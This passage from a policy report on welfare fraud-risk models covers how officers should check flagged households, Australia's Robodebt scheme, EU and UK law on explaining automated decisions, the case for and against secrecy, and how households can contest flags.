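2. Test entitlement against the rules. She lists the conditions of the benefit and marks those that the file already proves. Frequent moves and other unusual facts drop out here if they don't affect any condition.
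3. Look for innocent explanations. For each remaining doubt, she thinks about how an honest household could have ended up with the same record, and which document would settle the question.
4. Hear the household. She says plainly what she needs to know and offers a phone call or an appointment as well as an online message. If nobody replies, she tries another way of reaching them, and asks the employer or bank herself if the law lets her. She doesn't treat silence as an admission.
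5. Keep payments going in the meantime. The exception is strong evidence of a loss that the agency could not recover, such as a statement from the real owner of a stolen identity that she never claimed.
6. Record what she found and what part the flag played. The record should include where each fact came from and what the household said about it. If the decision would no longer make sense with the score deleted from the file, she doesn't have enough evidence.
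7. Close clean cases and report the false flag. She tells the household that the check is over, and tells the model's owners what was wrong, so that the same mistake doesn't flag the family again next year.

A manager may object that this takes too long. Suppose it doubles the cost of a check from £60 to £120. With the other values unchanged, a check would be worthwhile only if the chance of an irregularity were at least about 7.8%, up from 4.9%. Checking the top 100 households would still be worthwhile, but checking those ranked 101 to 500, with a 6.25% chance, would not. The agency should then check fewer households rather than check all 500 badly.

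### Questions for the model's owners

The officer can't inspect the model, but the team that runs it should be able to answer five questions.

| Question | How the answer helps |
|---|---|
| How often are flags right at this threshold? | It shows how much weight to give the flag. "Three times better than random" is not enough without the base rate. |
| What counted as "wrong" in the training data? | It shows whether to expect fraud, an honest mistake, an official's mistake or just a past refusal. |
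| Which groups does the model wrongly flag more often? | It shows where a flag is weaker evidence, and where honest people face more checks. |
| Which facts usually affect the score most? | It suggests which records to verify first. |
| Does the list include random cases, and how many? | If half the cases are random, the average chance of an irregularity is 6% instead of 9%. |

The team's answers should describe the whole list, because an officer who is told which facts raised this household's score may start looking for ways to confirm them. She needs to know how many cases on the list are random, but not which ones.

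If the score's owners don't answer her questions, the officer has no grounds for treating a flagged case as more likely to be fraud than one picked at random. She should assume the programme's base rate, do the lightest version of the check, and note in the file that she asked. Her supervisor should then put the questions in writing and set a date for a reply. If the owners still can't say how often their flags are right, managers should stop using the list. Fear of helping fraudsters is a poor reason to withhold that figure, because knowing that flags are right 9% of the time wouldn't help anyone avoid one.

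### An invented family

Suppose Ana Kovac lives with her two children on the ground floor of 14 Harbour Lane. Marko Kovac, her late husband's brother, rents the floor above. Ana receives a benefit of £900 a month as a single parent with savings under £6,000, and the benefit falls by 50p for every pound she earns in a month. From June to August she packs fruit for £800 a month in cash. She reports these earnings, but a fraud model flags her.

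The officer isn't told why Ana was flagged, but she sees three records that look bad. The address register shows a man with Ana's surname living in her home. A bank register links Ana to an account containing £11,000 in the name of Anna Kovacs. The tax record shows £2,400 of earnings for the year, although Ana reported nothing in nine of the twelve months. An officer who accepted the first two records without checking them could end Ana's benefit that afternoon.

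The officer first checks the source records. The software matched the bank account to Ana by a similar name and the year of birth. The full dates of birth differ, so the account belongs to another woman, and the officer doesn't have to mention it to Ana. The address register has a single entry for the house. The rules allow two adults to share an address unless they live as a couple, and they allow seasonal work if Ana reports each month's pay.

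The officer calls Ana, who explains that the house contains two flats. She sends her tenancy agreement and an electricity bill for her own meter, and the farm confirms which weeks she worked. Her payments continue throughout. The officer closes the case and reports that the records had wrongly treated the two flats as one home and two women as the same person.

The procedure also protects Ana from a false debt. If the officer had spread the £2,400 evenly over the year, she would have counted £200 in each of the nine months when Ana earned nothing, and demanded £900 that Ana did not owe (9 × £200 × 0.5).

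Suppose the account does belong to Ana and contains £2,000, and its statements show the farm also paid her £600 a month from November to March. Following the same procedure, the officer shows Ana the five payments and asks about them, because she may have been collecting a relative's wages. If she has no such explanation, the agency overpaid her 5 × £600 × 0.5 = £1,500, and the officer can reclaim it and refer the question of dishonesty to an investigator. The officer would miss winter wages that the farm paid in cash and never recorded, but suspending Ana because of her score would not have uncovered those either.

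### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Department of Human Services did almost the opposite of this in the scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* dates the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019. It used data matching and a fixed formula, with no machine learning. Computers compared the income people on benefits had declared with the yearly totals employers had sent to the tax office.

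Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* gives the official inquiry's account of the process. If the totals disagreed, the department told the person to go online and explain. If she did not reply, or her details did not explain the gap, the system divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights of the job. It then treated any excess as a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

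Like the averaging in Michigan's MiDAS system, this could make an honest person appear to owe money. If a student worked for only half a year but her employer entered the whole year as her period of work, the system attributed income to her in fortnights when she had earned nothing.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) explains that averaging income was acceptable when other evidence showed that the person's income had been regular, for example because she confirmed it. Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year by reading the file and speaking to the person. They could also require information from her employer. Robodebt was meant to deal with 866,857 possible overpayments with as little staff involvement as possible. People had to produce evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, which nobody had warned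 them to keep.

The department had reason to know this would go wrong. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond when the department tried to contact them. The department later said that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither figure shows how many people owed money, because failing to reply could create a debt.

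The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaged debts might be unlawful, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging. Two departments later deceived the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Commission knew of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them.

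In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not, "without more", show that someone had received benefits she was not entitled to (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A risk score also cannot show this without other evidence.

Counts of the people affected by Robodebt vary. The New Daily (2023) quotes the minister Bill Shorten's figure of 433,000 victims, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

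The government also settled a class action for A$112 million in November 2020, and a further settlement followed after the Royal Commission uncovered new information. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved this second settlement, worth A$548.5 million, in June 2026. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That matches the written-off debts plus the two settlements, so most of it is probably money the government had no lawful basis for claiming.

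Compensation payments to robodebt victims are due before the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). In September, Parliament passed the bill that protects the payments from income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The company that funded the lawsuit is still appealing over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

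Much of the later guidance for officials would restore what officers used to do. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that the agency record anything that could make it hard for a person to respond to a check. The agency should not start or continue recovering a disputed debt unless the law expressly allows it. Where decisions are automated, it should explain the process in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also wants managers to consult frontline staff about new programmes and respond to their feedback. The report lists 57 recommendations. According to Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, the government counts 56 and accepted all of them, some only in principle.

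### Blame and workload targets

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the person closest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Green's worry about officers taking the blame for their managers' choices is an example.

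It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they can control. The officer should be accountable for checking the sources, hearing the household's account and basing her decision on evidence. Managers should be accountable for the choice of model, the threshold, the time they give the officer and whether anyone answers her questions.

In Australia, investigators focused on the people who designed and ran the robodebt scheme. A taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct a total of 97 times, according to SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* examined six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two. One had misled another department while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled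 the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either for prosecution because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

Targets can push officers into mistakes that are not really their fault. The Royal Commission found that Robodebt's managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved. Suppose managers expect officers to find irregularities in 15% of the 500 cases on the invented list, or 75 cases. Only 45 of the households have irregularities, so officers could meet the target only by wrongly reporting irregularities in at least 30 honest households. A target for completed reviews is less harmful if a clean case counts as much as a debt, but it still encourages officers to rush.

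### When to escalate and when to refuse

An officer should tell her supervisor if the model's owners don't answer her questions, if the same fault keeps producing false flags, or if one group's flags seem wrong unusually often. She may be mistaken, since she sees only her own cases, but someone with all the figures can check.

An officer needs stronger grounds for refusing an instruction than disliking the policy behind it. Otherwise she would treat claimants according to her own opinions, and elected governments are entitled to have officials carry out lawful policies. But she should refuse to record something she knows is false, to ignore evidence that a household is entitled, or to end a benefit without the finding the law requires. She can refuse that one act in writing, say what evidence would change her mind, and carry on with the rest of the case.

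Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer on Robodebt, had such grounds. In early 2016 she wrote that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". She told her supervisor, a help desk and her directors, and in January 2017 she emailed the head of the department, who failed to engage with her concerns. Another employee told the government that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. Taylor retired in mid-2017, according to The Canberra Times, more than two years before the scheme ended. The Goulburn Post reports that the Royal Commission later said she had been "absolutely correct".

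Few officials pressed the matter as she did. The Australian Public Service Commission concluded that almost all of those it examined had failed to challenge the status quo as concerns emerged. Johnson (2023) reports that some frontline staff told the Royal Commission they had known the debts were illegal, but did so anonymously because they feared repercussions.

Officers therefore need a way to report problems outside their own department, and legal protection when they use it. Campaigners were still calling for better whistleblower protection in March 2026, according to The Point (2026). An outside body also needs evidence that managers can't easily dismiss. If the law allows her to share the files, an officer who has recorded the cause of every false flag can hand over forty cases with the same fault instead of a general complaint about the system.

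## The duty to give reasons and the case for secrecy

An officer who has recorded her evidence can tell a household why its benefit has changed, but often not why the agency chose to check that household. Agencies defend this secrecy by arguing that fraudsters would exploit the information, and most legal systems let agencies withhold much of it.

### Selection reasons and decision reasons

A selection reason explains why an agency picked a household for a check, while decision reasons are the facts and rules that justify changing its benefit. Suppose the officer in the earlier example had ended Ana Kovac's benefit over the £11,000 bank account. Her letter would have had to mention the account, and Ana could have replied that it belonged to another woman, without knowing that a model had flagged her. In fact, the officer closed the case without changing her benefit, so there was no decision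 to explain, even though Ana had spent time finding her tenancy agreement and an electricity bill.

The duty to give reasons usually covers decisions that change somebody's rights but not the opening of a check, which counts as a preparatory step. A sensible argument for this is that a household entitled to a benefit should keep it whatever prompted the check, and that tax authorities also audit people without explaining why.

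But an agency can give correct reasons for every decision and still select people badly, for example by checking migrants twice as often as anyone else. Of the 500 flagged households in the invented example, 455 are in order, so if officers judge every case correctly, about nine in ten of the people they check will never receive reasons for a decision. These people need less explanation than someone who loses her benefit, and it would usually be enough to tell them that a model selected them, which records it used and where the records came from.

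*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 experts in AI regulation to advise both the French family benefits agency and a claimant flagged by its model. The experts distinguished descriptive explanations, which roughly cover how a system works, from normative ones, which cover whether its use is justified. They also thought neither explanations nor ways to contest a result would achieve much if the policy behind the system was flawed.

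### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to giving people a right to know why they were selected. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A welfare agency may make such decisions if a law authorises them and protects people's interests. Article 15 lets people obtain the personal data that an organisation holds about them and any available information about where the data came from. If Article 22 covers the decision, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

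Agencies usually reply that Article 22 doesn't apply because an officer decides. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that defence in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual facts and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

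The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. Without the Court's reading, the woman could have been unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated it.

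When a model flags a welfare case, the ruling covers a decision to end the benefit only if officers largely follow the model. If officers ended benefits in 480 of 500 flagged cases, they would be drawing strongly on the score. If they ended benefits in 45 of those cases after finding undeclared jobs or savings, the decisions would rest on that evidence.

It is harder to say whether Article 22 covers the selection itself. When a computer sends the 500 households with the highest scores straight to officers, no human takes part in choosing them. Article 22 would apply if being checked affects a household about as seriously as a legal decision does. A request for one payslip probably doesn't, but a held payment or a long investigation with a home visit might. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't settle how serious the effect must be, because a refused loan was plainly serious enough.

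Someone whose case falls outside Article 22 can still use the ordinary right of access. A score about a person is personal data, so that person can ask for it and the records behind it. A family could use such a request to discover that the address register lists its home twice.

### What a meaningful explanation contains

In February 2025 the Court of Justice set out what the "logic involved" means. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria was unfavourable. The Court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually used on her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be.

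An agency could write to the invented family with a score of 0.587 that a model selected them because they had received a benefit before, had three registered addresses and had declared assets, and that they would not have been on the list with two addresses. A table of weights alone would probably fail the Court's test, as would a sentence saying only that the model considers people's history. The ruling makes no exception for models as complicated as Rotterdam's, so agencies have a legal reason to choose simpler ones.

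Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person may see. A software firm that sells a fraud model to a welfare agency therefore can't block access just by marking the model confidential.

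Secrecy to prevent fraud has a separate legal basis. Article 23 of the GDPR allows national laws to limit the right of access for important public aims, including social security, if the limits are necessary and proportionate. An agency that relies on such a law has a stronger case for secrecy than one that cites only a vendor's contract, but it should still have to show what harm a particular disclosure would do.

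### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates the system as well as the individual decision. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced by the legal website Springlex, includes AI that authorities use to judge people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The exception for detecting financial fraud appears only in the entry on credit scoring, so a welfare agency can't rely on it.

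The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that looks for signs of fraud in applications for benefits such as sickness pay. A case handler then investigates the applications it flags. The Commission counts this software as high-risk because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. An agency therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by having an officer make the final decision.

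The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is not binding and acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce their outputs. A fixed formula written by staff, such as Robodebt's income averaging, would probably fall outside it, however much harm it did.

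Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard its output. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, which would answer some of the questions an officer should ask about her list.

Article 26 places duties on the deployer, here the welfare agency using the system. The agency must assign oversight to trained staff who have the authority to act, monitor how the system performs, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell people that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

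Article 86 adds a right to an explanation for anyone who faces a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. They can ask the agency what part the AI system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. The first explanation is close to a reason for selecting someone for a check, and the second is close to the reasons for the decision that followed. But a household whose check found nothing has no decision to ask about, unless being selected for the check counts as one.

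An agency might also rely on Recital 171 in the Act's preamble, also on Springlex, which describes the right as covering decisions "based mainly" on a system's output. The agency could argue that a refusal after a proper check rests mainly on bank statements. The claimant has a good reply, because Article 86 itself refers to decisions on the basis of the output, without the word "mainly", and a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it.

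The text of *Article 86, EU AI Act* also limits the right. National or EU law can make exceptions to it, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the GDPR's idea of an explanation also applies to the AI Act. BEUC wants guidelines that link explanations to ways of obtaining redress.

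### Which duties apply in December 2026

The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules only days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards developers were supposed to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that one of the standards was published that month and the rest were still in development.

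The dates below follow from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the timetable.

| Rule | When it applies to a benefits model |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, including social scoring | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to support staff's understanding of AI | Since 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Since 2 August 2026 on one reading |
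| High-risk duties, for a model first used on or after 2 December 2027 | From first use |
| High-risk duties, for a model already in use by then | When its design changes significantly, or by 2 August 2030 |

An agency that starts using a model on 1 December 2027 could therefore have 32 months longer to comply than one that starts a day later.

It is uncertain whether Article 86 applies yet. The postponement covers Articles 6 to 27, so Article 86 has applied since August on the Act's general timetable. But it concerns decisions that use high-risk systems, and the article that classifies benefits models as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. An agency can also argue that, for existing systems, the transitional rule delays everything in the Act except its bans. A claimant can reply that the EU chose which sections to postpone and didn't include Article 86. Until a court decides, she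 would do better to rely mainly on the GDPR and cite Article 86 as well.

### British law after the 2025 Act

British claimants have a right to know the reasons for a decision on their benefits. If a Universal Credit decision notice doesn't include the reasons, the claimant has a month to ask for a written statement of them. Claimants have no similar right to learn why the Department for Work and Pensions selected their claim for review.

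The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. The rules apply when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in a decision, and anyone judging whether there was has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings into account but don't have to follow them. Organisations can refuse people access to their personal data if disclosure would be likely to hinder the prevention or detection of crime.

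In its transparency record for the Universal Credit advances model, the DWP reports that there is no automated decision-making and that humans make all payment decisions, but it also compares the waiting time for flagged requests with the time for requests "approved automatically". So computers do approve some payments, and the model determines which other claimants wait for an officer. Claimants are unlikely to contest an automatic approval, but a flagged claimant might well want to contest the wait, and the department has no separate process for challenging the model. A one-day wait is probably not significant enough for the new rules to apply, though a much longer one could be.

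### Due process in the United States

American law concentrates on the hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), brought by New York City welfare recipients, the US Supreme Court held that the state must offer a hearing before it ends benefits that people live on. Recipients must receive timely notice of the reasons and be able to answer the evidence and question witnesses. The decision must rest only on the law and the evidence at the hearing. If an agency could say only that a family scored 0.8, the family would have no facts to answer.

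The Court has not required this much for every benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability payments before a hearing. It told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. Neither case gives people a right to know why an agency opened a check on them.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a formula produced the decision itself. Idaho used a statistical tool to set the yearly Medicaid care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. Some people's budgets fell sharply, and the notices didn't explain why. The state at first refused to release the formula, calling it a trade secret. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the cuts until the state sent adequate notices. The trial judge ruled in 2016 that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The state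 had thrown out much of the data it collected to build the tool.

Idaho's tool set the amount of money people received, so nobody could explain a cut without explaining the tool. With a fraud score, an officer can explain why a benefit ended without mentioning the flag that led her to check. The Idaho case still shows the value of opening a model to outsiders, because once the claimants' lawyers had the formula and the data, they found faults that better notices alone would not have revealed.

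Gilman argues that hearings are "essentially useless when the black box remains closed". This is true of a tool like Idaho's, but it overstates the problem for a benefit check that relies on ordinary evidence. Ana could win a hearing by showing that the bank account wasn't hers, even if the model stayed secret, but she could not use it to show that the agency selects people like her unfairly. Gilman also points out that remedies come years after the harm, and that due process binds governments while private firms now run much of the fraud detection.

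### What disclosure would reveal

Agencies' main argument for secrecy is that people would use the information to cheat. This justifies withholding information only if disclosing it would reveal the model's criteria, people could change the features the model uses, they would do so to cheat, and no narrower disclosure would be enough.

Much of what agencies withhold would not reveal the criteria. Citing the law enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the DWP withheld 17 fields of its transparency record, including 16 of the 27 that describe the model and its data. A list of the model's inputs could clearly help a fraudster, and so could the data-sharing agreements, by showing which banks or agencies to avoid. The version number or the quantity of training data seems unlikely to help. The department even withheld the model's name, although the record's title gives one.

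Sweden's Social Insurance Agency was even more secretive. It would not tell Lighthouse Reports how many people its model had flagged, or whether it had trained its models on random samples. As a test, the reporters asked for information they knew was in the agency's annual reports, and the agency told them it was confidential. The authority that supervises the agency later gave them a dataset that the agency had refused to release.

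The Swedish agency also refused to justify how it estimates fraud. Caseworkers check a random sample of parents' applications, and the agency counts an application as fraudulent if it contains at least two wrongly paid days, without investigating intent. Nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes count as fraudulent under this rule, but just over 6% would with a cut-off of four days. The agency said that explaining its choice would help fraudsters. However, it uses the cut-off only to estimate fraud nationally, not to select people for checks, so fraudsters could not use it to avoid being checked. The estimate is also one of the agency's main justifications for its secrecy.

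Exact scores, however, can reveal a model's weights. In the invented additive model, a household with none of the three facts scores 0.354, and one that has had three addresses but has neither of the other facts scores 0.450. Anyone can turn a score *s* back into points with the formula ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which gives −0.60 and −0.20. The difference, 0.40, is the weight for three addresses. Two more households, one for each of the other facts, would reveal the remaining weights. A model with 15 yes-or-no facts would take 16 suitable households. An agency therefore has a good reason to describe the main facts in words and withhold exact scores.

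### Which features people can change

People cannot change their age or whether they received a benefit five years ago, so publishing how such features affect the score could expose discrimination without helping anyone avoid a check. The Swedish agency refused to release its results by demographic group and never explained how releasing them would help people evade an investigation.

Other features are easy to change. The invented family would drop below the threshold if it stopped declaring its assets. In France's older model, a recent email to the family benefits agency lowered a person's score, so a fraudster who knew this could have sent one every few weeks. Secrecy would guard against this, but so would removing the rule. An agency should also question how useful a feature is if anyone can manipulate it by sending an email.

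Some changes that claimants make to lower their scores would be welcome. For example, if late reporting raises the score, a claimant who learns this can lower hers by reporting on time, and the agency will have fewer errors to correct.

### Who would use the information to cheat

Someone who has made an honest mistake has no reason to avoid a check, because she doesn't know about the mistake. This weakens the argument for secrecy where most irregularities are errors. The point applies less in the UK, where the DWP attributes about two-thirds of its overpayments to fraud.

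Organised fraudsters have the strongest motive to game the scores but depend least on published information, because a gang can submit dozens of false claims with different details and see which ones the agency holds up. Publication would still save the gang time and money. The random cases that the DWP mixes into its reviews offer some protection against this testing, because a held claim may not have been high-risk.

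Some of the best evidence that people exploit a known formula comes from Colombia. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover studied a poverty score used to decide who qualified for social programmes. Around the time local officials received the formula, unusually many families began to score just below the cut-off for help. The effect was stronger where mayoral elections were more competitive. This is a serious warning about publishing exact weights, but the score decided who was eligible rather than who was checked for fraud, and the evidence pointed to local officials and politicians more than to claimants.

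An agency can estimate how much evasion it could tolerate. Suppose 15 of the 45 irregular households on the invented list learn to avoid it, and honest households take their places. Precision falls from 9% to 6%, and the agency loses £30,000 of findings (15 × £2,000). With the values used earlier, checks are worthwhile above 4.9% precision, so the list would still be useful. If 25 households avoided it, precision would fall to 4% and the checks would no longer be worthwhile.

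Agencies that check a random sample could measure how publication affects a model's performance by comparing its lift before and after. This would be difficult for France's agency, which put its code online in 2026, because it changed the model at the same time.

### Closed inspection and open publication

When publishing information would help people cheat, an agency can often still show it to fewer people. The DWP let the IMA, the citizens' rights monitor, inspect information about its advances model, partly during a visit to the department. This allowed the IMA to ask about nationality in the model without the department publishing its criteria.

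The inspection gives claimants less reassurance. The IMA published only a general account of what the department had told it, with no figures or description of any tests. It also drew on the department's own fairness assessment and transparency record, and on reports by the National Audit Office and the data protection regulator. Its public summary does not show that its staff ran the model or looked for facts that act as proxies for nationality. A closed inspection would be more convincing if the inspectors chose the tests themselves and published their questions, their methods and a conclusion on each point.

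The amended AI Act provides for inspections of this kind. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request a system's documentation through the national regulator for AI, which must obtain it from the developer or the agency if necessary. But much of the documentation won't be required until the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect.

Amsterdam was far more open about Smart Check, which it described in a public register. The model's inputs and threshold are now public too. The city ended the pilot because of bias and poor results, not because applicants had learned to avoid being flagged. But the live pilot was too small to show that this much openness would be safe in a large system over many years.

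### Spain's BOSCO ruling

Agencies also defend secrecy on grounds of intellectual property and computer security. Spain's Supreme Court considered both in September 2025, in a case about BOSCO, a government program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, which campaigns for open government, had asked for the source code after finding that the program was rejecting some eligible people. The government refused, and two lower courts upheld the refusal.

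The Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to the code. It held that the public has a strong interest in checking software that determines people's access to social benefits, and that intellectual property does not automatically outweigh that interest, especially when the state owns the program. It also found that the possible security risks did not justify withholding the code entirely.

The ruling gives less guidance on fraud models. BOSCO applies conditions set out in public law, and an applicant who meets them is not cheating. A fraud model's criteria are usually not in any law, so an agency can still argue that publishing them would help people avoid checks. After the ruling, a Spanish agency would need evidence for that argument and could not withhold the criteria just because it owns the code.

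### Who could see what

Different people need different information about a model, and most of them don't need its weights, but agencies often treat disclosure as a choice between publishing the model and hiding it.

| Who | What they could see | What the agency could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | How often flags are right and for whom they are less reliable. After she decides, why the model selected the case | The selection reason until she has decided |
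| Claimant | Full decision reasons, her own records and their sources, and the main facts behind her selection | Exact scores and weights |
| Representative | Everything the claimant can see, and technical details under a duty of confidence if the case depends on them | Other people's records |
| Court | Anything relevant to the dispute, in private if necessary | Nothing relevant |
| Auditor | The model, its data and its outcomes, with the power to run tests | Names and other details that identify people, if the tests don't need them |
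| Public | The model's purpose, legal basis, training label, error rates and results for different groups | Features that people could easily fake, and current weights |

The agency might reasonably wait until a check is over to tell a claimant why she was selected, if telling her earlier would let her destroy evidence. But it should never withhold a fact that it relies on to cut her benefit. Showing secret evidence only to a representative who can't discuss it with the claimant is a poor substitute for telling the claimant herself, because she may be the only person who knows, for example, that a bank account listed as hers belongs to somebody else.

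Some useful figures would be safe to publish immediately, such as the number of advance requests that the DWP's model flags. Outsiders need this number to judge the model, and it would not help a fraudster avoid being flagged.

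## How a flag, a decision or a system can be challenged

A family that learns why it is on a fraud list can do little with that information unless someone has the power and the duty to correct mistakes. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person, or someone acting for them, to challenge an outcome and have it changed. *Contestable AI by Design* uses the word more broadly, for systems that respond throughout their life to challenges from the people they affect. The broader meaning suits fraud scores because a household can have good reason to complain long before an officer makes a decision about its benefit.

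### Five things a household can dispute

The invented family with a score of 0.587 was on the list because a register listed one home in Mill Road twice. The family could dispute any of five things, depending on what happened next.

| What is wrong | Who can challenge it | What they need to know | Who can put it right | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record: the register lists one home twice | The family | What its file contains and where each entry came from | The body that keeps the record, then a data protection authority or court | A corrected record and a new score |
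| An inference: the family moved because its landlords sold up | The family or its adviser | The main facts behind the flag | Usually only the agency | A note that stops the same facts from triggering another check |
| The use of the score: the agency held a payment because of it | The family, or a charity acting for it | That a model flagged the family, and what followed | A complaints body, data protection authority or court | Release of the payment, compensation, or an end to that use |
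| The decision: an officer ended the benefit | The family | The reasons and the evidence | The agency, then a tribunal | The benefit restored, with arrears |
| The system: the model flags one group too often | Affected people, charities, unions, equality bodies | Error rates, results by group and the legal basis | A court or regulator | A changed model, or none |

The family's legal rights are strongest when a record is wrong. Under the GDPR, it can have inaccurate data corrected and can usually stop an agency from using a disputed entry while the agency verifies it. The agency must normally pass the correction on to anyone it gave the data to. National law can limit these rights in fraud work. Correcting the register would bring the family's score below the threshold but would not automatically cancel a check that had already begun, so the family should ask for both the correction and the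 cancellation.

A wrong inference is harder to dispute than a wrong record, because the records behind it may all be correct. Households that move often may have more irregularities on average, and one honest family can't disprove that. The family can only supply information the model lacks, such as a letter from the landlord.

The family can dispute the use of the score through the GDPR's right to object to profiling by a public authority. The agency must then stop the profiling unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh the family's interests. Preventing fraud could be such a ground, though it justifies a quick look at the file more easily than withholding the rent money.

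### What an appeal leaves out

A tribunal normally decides whether somebody is entitled to a benefit, which covers only one row of the table. The DWP has no separate process for challenging the model that flags requests for Universal Credit advances. A claimant can dispute an officer's refusal. If the model flags her request and an officer approves it a week later, however, she has gone a week without money and has nothing to appeal against, because the decision was in her favour. She can complain about the delay, but if the officer followed the procedure, whoever handles the complaint has little reason to ask why the model flagged her request.

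The 455 honest households on the invented list would also have nothing to appeal against if officers judged their cases correctly. The agency would then learn nothing about the model from appeal statistics. It could go years without losing an appeal even if nine in ten of its flags were wrong, or if it flagged older claimants far more often than younger ones.

Even a successful appeal may help only the person who brought it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns that appeals, which should be a last line of defence, can become an excuse for not reforming the system behind them. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaged income could not prove a debt. An appeal by the department could have led to a published ruling, but the department didn't appeal and went on averaging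 other people's income. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought with free help from Victoria Legal Aid.

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) recommends Australian administrative law as a model for anyone designing ways to challenge algorithms, because 40 years of refinement have made it comprehensive. It is a useful model, but Robodebt ran under it for four years. People had rights of appeal, but the department had no effective duty to apply a ruling against it to later cases.

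### Fear, cost and the need for help

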